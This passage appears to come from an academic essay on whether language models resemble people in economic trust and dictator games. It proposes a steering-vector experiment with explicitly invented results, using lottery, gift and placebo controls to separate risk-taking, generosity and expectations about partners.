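Horton and two colleagues make a stronger case for similarity. They argue that language models are implicit models of human beings, because they learn from vast amounts of text about human decisions and their developers then train them to respond as people would. Economists could therefore use them to explore ideas cheaply before testing real people. Horton advises Anthropic, and all three have a financial interest in a company that provides software for simulating people in this way.

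In one test, the researchers instructed agents to care about equality, efficiency or their own gain, then chose a mix of agents that matched human choices in simple dictator games. The same mix predicted human choices in more complicated two-stage games far better than models without these instructions. Predicting new games is harder to explain by memory than repeating old results. Horton and colleagues compare it to a student learning the principle behind an exam answer instead of memorising the answer.

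*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion from dictator games. Giving models human-like identities did not make them behave like people. Their generosity varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, with no clear pattern. Ma infers that models do not capture the internal processes of human decisions. The behaviour alone can't establish that, but it shows that a human identity in the prompt is not enough to make a model a substitute for a person.

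The two results are compatible. Horton and colleagues told their agents what to care about and fitted the mix to human data, while Ma gave agents identities and observed how they behaved. A model may predict well what a selfish or fair-minded person would do, yet not resemble a typical person when it isn't told what to value. An agent told to fear betrayal might demand better odds from a person than from a lottery, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants did. This would show that the agent understood the instruction, but it would not explain why people demand better odds.

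Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solution to famous games, while people depart from it because their ability to calculate is limited. Retrieval is plausible, but models often don't give the textbook solution. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that solution is never to cooperate, yet Teo's own survey includes a result in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. GPT-4's transfers in the trust game were also far from the textbook answer of zero.

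Even a close match with human behaviour can mislead about its cause. Horton and colleagues repeated an experiment by Ryan Oprea in which people valued lotteries and "mirrors", which look like lotteries but pay the lottery's average payout for certain. People often overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and economists usually attribute this to people's attitudes to risk. Oprea found the same pattern for mirrors, which involve no risk.

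The models' valuations of lotteries and mirrors also moved together. The more capable models mostly gave the average, but showed the human pattern when the prompt told them they were very bad at maths. An apparent attitude to risk may therefore be a response to a complicated question, or an imitation of someone who finds it complicated.

Models also seem to match people less well on interaction effects, which are what a lottery control measures. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of published main effects but only 46–63% of interactions. Some of the interactions it missed may be false findings in the original human studies, since detecting an interaction takes a large sample. Still, a model's result in the four-group design is poor evidence of what people would do.

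A result about the model itself doesn't need such a match. Suppose a steering vector raises transfers to a described person by $2 more than it raises stakes in a matched lottery, across eight models and a dozen wordings. A researcher can conclude that the vector affects the models' treatment of people and lotteries differently, and that this probably holds for similar models and prompts. If the models' forecasts and transfers also follow changes in the partner's incentives, the researcher can also conclude that the models use expectations about the partner. These conclusions don't require the models to have bodies, but interpreting the $2 difference as a reduction in betrayal aversion would.

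## What would a convincing test look like?

The experiment below is a proposal with invented results. It tests open-weight language models using Cox's gift with no return, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's two lotteries, and the placebo from the oxytocin studies.

Economists have already combined several of these controls in studies of people. The registered plan for *Decomposing Trust* (Engelmann, 2019) has 200 participants play a trust game and then make similar choices in which a draw from an urn replaces the trustee's decision. Only some of these choices affect another participant. Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) found that beliefs about the trustee were a key driver of trust, and that other motives mattered only when those beliefs were optimistic enough. A test that offered only poor odds could therefore miss the other motives.

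They also prefer comparing conditions over measuring risk attitude in a separate task and adjusting for it statistically, which is the more common method. If the separate task measures risk attitude badly, the adjustment removes only part of the effect of risk attitude, and the rest can be mistaken for trust.

### Four ways to send money

The model starts with 70 units and can send any multiple of 10. In the first three versions, each unit sent becomes 2.5 units, of which either 1.9 or 0.4 come back.

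| Version | What decides the return | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Another participant | That participant |
| Chance with recipient | A device | A participant who makes no decision |
| Chance alone | A device | Nobody |
| Giving | Nothing comes back | A participant who makes no decision |

If the model sends 30 units, they become 75. The higher return brings back 57, leaving the model with 97 units and the other participant with 18. The lower return brings back 12, leaving them with 52 and 63. If p is the chance of the higher return, sending money breaks even when

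1.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 1, so p = 0.4

The stated odds vary across the prompts from 20% to 60% in steps of 5 points, with four values on each side of break-even. Fetchenhauer and Dunning used two values, but a test of models needs more because many models switch from sending nothing to sending everything within one step. If a treatment makes such a model switch one step earlier, its average transfer over the nine odds rises by 70/9, or about 8 units.

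In the giving version, the recipient gets 1.5 units for each unit sent, the same amount the other participant would keep on average in the partner version (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.5). The model loses everything it gives away, but on average it loses nothing by sending money in the other versions. Researchers should therefore use the gift to check whether the treatment changes generosity, and not subtract it from the transfers.

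### Details that could spoil the result

A model trained on descriptions of the trust game may repeat a published result if the test uses $10 and a tripled transfer. The unusual payoffs make this less likely. Also, 70 units can't be split in half in steps of 10, so a model that tends to offer half has no obvious amount to choose.

Researchers could also test for copying directly. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) did this by including reports of how people had chosen between lotteries in its prompts. One version reported that 75% had rejected Lottery E, and another that 65% had accepted it. Researchers could similarly tell the model that earlier players had sent more to partners, or more to devices. If the model's own preference reversed with the report, its behaviour without a report might also be copied from descriptions of people in its training data.

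The two prompts should differ only in what decides the return. "Participant B selects the return" becomes "A device selects the return", and both prompts state that the higher return came back in, for instance, 30 of the last 100 rounds. The first should add that Participant B belongs to the same group as the earlier participants, and the second that the device's settings have not changed. The device prompt must not contain the word "trust", which Xie and colleagues left in their chance versions, and should preferably avoid "random", which might lead a model to ignore the device's record.

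Bohnet and Zeckhauser also used neutral labels, and gave participants a quiz before they made their decisions. One to three people in each session misunderstood the game at first. Researchers can quiz a model in a separate call by asking what both participants would have after a transfer of 30 units. They should exclude models that fail the quiz without any treatment, and report whether the treatment causes mistakes.

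The treatment is a steering vector built from pairs of texts in which people keep or break commitments. The sham is a vector of the same size, added at the same layers, but built from texts about ripe or rotten fruit. These texts have a similar contrast between good and bad but don't describe anyone's conduct. Texts about reliable and faulty machines would make a poor sham, because they might raise transfers to the device and exaggerate the difference between the groups. A third vector, built to increase risk-taking, is a positive control and should raise transfers in both chance versions.

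The researchers ask the model, in separate calls, how many of the next 100 rounds will bring the higher return from the partner and how many from the device. Engelmann and colleagues' registered plan includes a second way to measure beliefs. Participants choose between two bets with the same prizes, one on an urn with known contents and one on an urn filled to match the trustees' decisions. The point at which a person switches between the urns shows what she believes about the trustees. Similar choices could be given to a model, and would help detect a treatment that changes only how it writes percentages.

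The test should present each chance version with three different devices, such as a wheel, a deck of cards and a computer program. People's lottery choices often predict their trust poorly. However, Montoya Herrera and Willinger measured both risk tolerance and trust in several ways and found a positive association between them in a representative sample of 1,154 French people.

The experiment also needs several models. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) used 36 investment-game prompts to test ways of building trust. Most of these raised investment by Google's Gemini but made little difference to the GPT and DeepSeek models. When the stakes were low, one of the three also had little room to invest more, because it already invested about 79% of its budget without any attempt to build trust.

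Suppose the researchers write each prompt in 20 ways and give every version to twelve open-weight models from different developers. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) also gave the same people more than one game, to control for differences between individuals, but had to vary the order of the games. That isn't necessary with models, because they can answer each prompt in a new conversation, with no memory of the others.

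For models that answer immediately, the researchers can calculate the average transfer from the probability that the model gives to each amount, as Zhang and colleagues did:

average transfer = Σ x × P(x) / Σ P(x)

Here x is an amount the model could send and P(x) is the probability that it sends x. For models that reason before answering, the researchers would have to collect several complete answers to each prompt. Kumar and colleagues collected 24.

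### Working out the effects

These are the invented average transfers, in units out of 70:

| Version | Treatment | Sham | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 41 | 29 | 12 |
| Chance with recipient | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| Chance alone | 32 | 31 | 1 |
| Giving | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The effect of adding a recipient is the transfer in "chance with recipient" minus the transfer in "chance alone". It is 34 − 31 = 3 units with the sham and 36 − 32 = 4 with the treatment.

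The effect of letting the other participant choose is the transfer in "partner" minus the transfer in "chance with recipient". It is 29 − 34 = −5 units with the sham and 41 − 36 = 5 units with the treatment. With the sham, the models were therefore more reluctant to depend on a partner than on a device, and the treatment reversed this.

The treatment's 12-unit effect on transfers to a partner has three parts:

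12 = 1 + (2 − 1) + (12 − 2) = 1 + 1 + 10

The first unit also appears when chance decides and nobody else is involved, so it reflects a greater readiness to take risks. The second appears only when there is a recipient, and the small increase in giving suggests that it is generosity. The other 10 units appear only when the partner chooses, and they are the interaction effect. Comparing the partner version with chance alone would have given 11 units, because the difference would have included the generosity.

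The design produces 30,720 average transfers, but they come from only twelve models. If the interaction effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 9 units, the standard error of its mean is 9/√12, or 2.6 units, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16. In models like these, the treatment probably affects transfers to partners specifically, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

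The claim that the treatment barely affects risk-taking needs its own test. The researchers could decide in advance that an effect of less than 4 units is negligible, since 4 units is about half of one step in a model's switching point. If the 2-unit effect in "chance with recipient" has a standard deviation of 2.5 across models, its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 units. The effect is then statistically significant but negligible.

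The average over the three devices could still hide a larger effect with one of them. If the treatment raised transfers by 5 units with the computer program, the interaction effect measured against that device would be only 7 units. The researchers should report the lowest of the three interaction effects, and claim a specific effect only if the confidence interval for that estimate also excludes zero.

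### Do the forecasts explain the transfers?

Averaged over the nine odds, the record implies a 40% chance of the higher return. Suppose the models forecast the following:

| | Treatment | Sham | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| Device | 41% | 40% | 1 point |

The treatment made the models more optimistic about partners in particular. To find out whether 9 points is enough to explain the change in transfers, the researchers need to know how strongly transfers respond to forecasts.

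Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, propose testing whether beliefs cause actions by telling players about outside changes to the events they are forecasting. The researchers can do this by changing the partner's record from 20% to 60%. Suppose that, with the sham, this raises the average forecast from 19% to 55% and the average transfer from 9 to 49 units. Transfers then rise by 40/36, or about 1.1 units, for each percentage point of the forecast. The treatment's 9-point rise in forecasts should therefore add about 10 units, leaving 2 of the 12 added units to explain. The treatment also added 2 units when chance decided the outcome and there was a recipient.

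The researchers should take this rate from the partner version. The rate may be higher in a lottery, as it was for Sonsino and colleagues' students. Using the lottery rate could then make a small change in forecasts seem to explain a large change in transfers.

A test is also more convincing if it applies the treatment at several strengths and checks whether forecasts and transfers rise together. Kumar and colleagues varied the proportion of antisocial texts in their training data. At 1%, models trained on either of two versions of these texts endorsed the claims about AI users 64.4% of the time, but those trained on one version sent a stranger $4.38 on average, while those trained on the other sent $5.41. Asking about users in general therefore can't replace asking for a forecast of what this particular partner will return.

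### From patterns to conclusions

The invented results fit the second row of this table. "Rises" means that the treatment raises the amount compared with the sham.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers rise equally in the partner version and both chance versions, but giving does not | General risk behaviour | The model may have expectations about partners that the treatment did not change |
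| Transfers rise only in the partner version, and so does the forecast for partners | Social modelling | The model may have learned better odds for partners without considering their aims |
| Transfers rise only in the partner version, but the forecast does not | A preference for depending on people, or a response to wording | The forecast question may have missed a change in expectations |
| Transfers rise in the partner version, in chance with recipient and in giving, but not in chance alone | Generosity | A smaller change in expectations may also be present |
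| All four versions rise equally | A tendency to send more, or to choose larger numbers | The treatment may also have changed risk-taking or expectations by amounts too small to see |
| The forecast for partners rises, but no transfers do | An expectation that the model does not use here | Another motive may have cancelled out its effect |

Zhang and colleagues built their steering vector from the dictator game, so it probably represents generosity. If generosity fully explains the vector's effect in the trust game, the vector should also raise transfers when chance decides the return and a recipient gets the rest, but have no effect when there is no recipient.

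Two further tests can narrow down the explanations in the second and third rows. In the first, researchers fix the odds by telling the model that 100 participants have already chosen, that exactly 30 of them selected the higher return, and that its partner will be drawn at random from the 100. The model should then forecast 30%, whatever it expects of people in general. If the interaction effect falls from 10 units to about zero, the treatment worked by changing expectations. If the effect stays near 10 and the model still forecasts 30%, the treatment changed something else, such as the model's aversion to depending on a person.

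The second test changes the partner's incentives. In the original game, the partner keeps 0.6 units for each unit sent if it selects the higher return and 2.1 if it selects the lower one. The researchers announce a bonus of 2 units for each unit sent, which the partner gets only if it selects the higher return. It would then earn 2.6 units for the higher return and 2.1 for the lower, so even a selfish partner should select the higher one. In the sham version, the partner gets the bonus whichever return it selects, so it earns 2.6 units for the higher return and 4.1 for the lower, and a selfish partner should still select the lower one.

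Suppose that, without steering, the models forecast a 37% chance of the higher return with no bonus, 38% with the sham bonus and 60% with the real one, and that they transfer more only with the real one. The past record is the same in all three cases, so a careful gambler who relied on it would not change its forecast. Generosity is also an unlikely explanation, because the other participant gains more from the sham bonus. The researchers should then attach the same bonuses to the device's result. If forecasts for the device also rose to 60%, the models would probably be reacting to the mention of a bonus for the higher return, since a device has no reason to want a bonus.

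The incentive test could also count against social modelling. Suppose a model correctly says in a quiz that the partner would earn more by choosing the higher return, but changes neither its forecast nor its transfer when the bonus is announced. It can calculate the partner's payoffs but does not use them to predict the partner's choice. If the same result appeared across many wordings and several bonus sizes, and the model did respond to changes in the partner's past record, that would be strong evidence that it was treating the partner as a source of payouts. If the forecast changed but the transfer did not, the model would have an expectation about the partner that did not influence its decision.

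Finding no interaction effect in the main experiment would be much weaker evidence against social modelling. The steering vector might not affect expectations about partners, or the stated record might leave the model little to predict. The result would count against social modelling as an explanation of the treatment's effect if forecasts for partners rose clearly, transfers had room to rise, and the confidence interval for the interaction effect lay entirely between −4 and 4 units.
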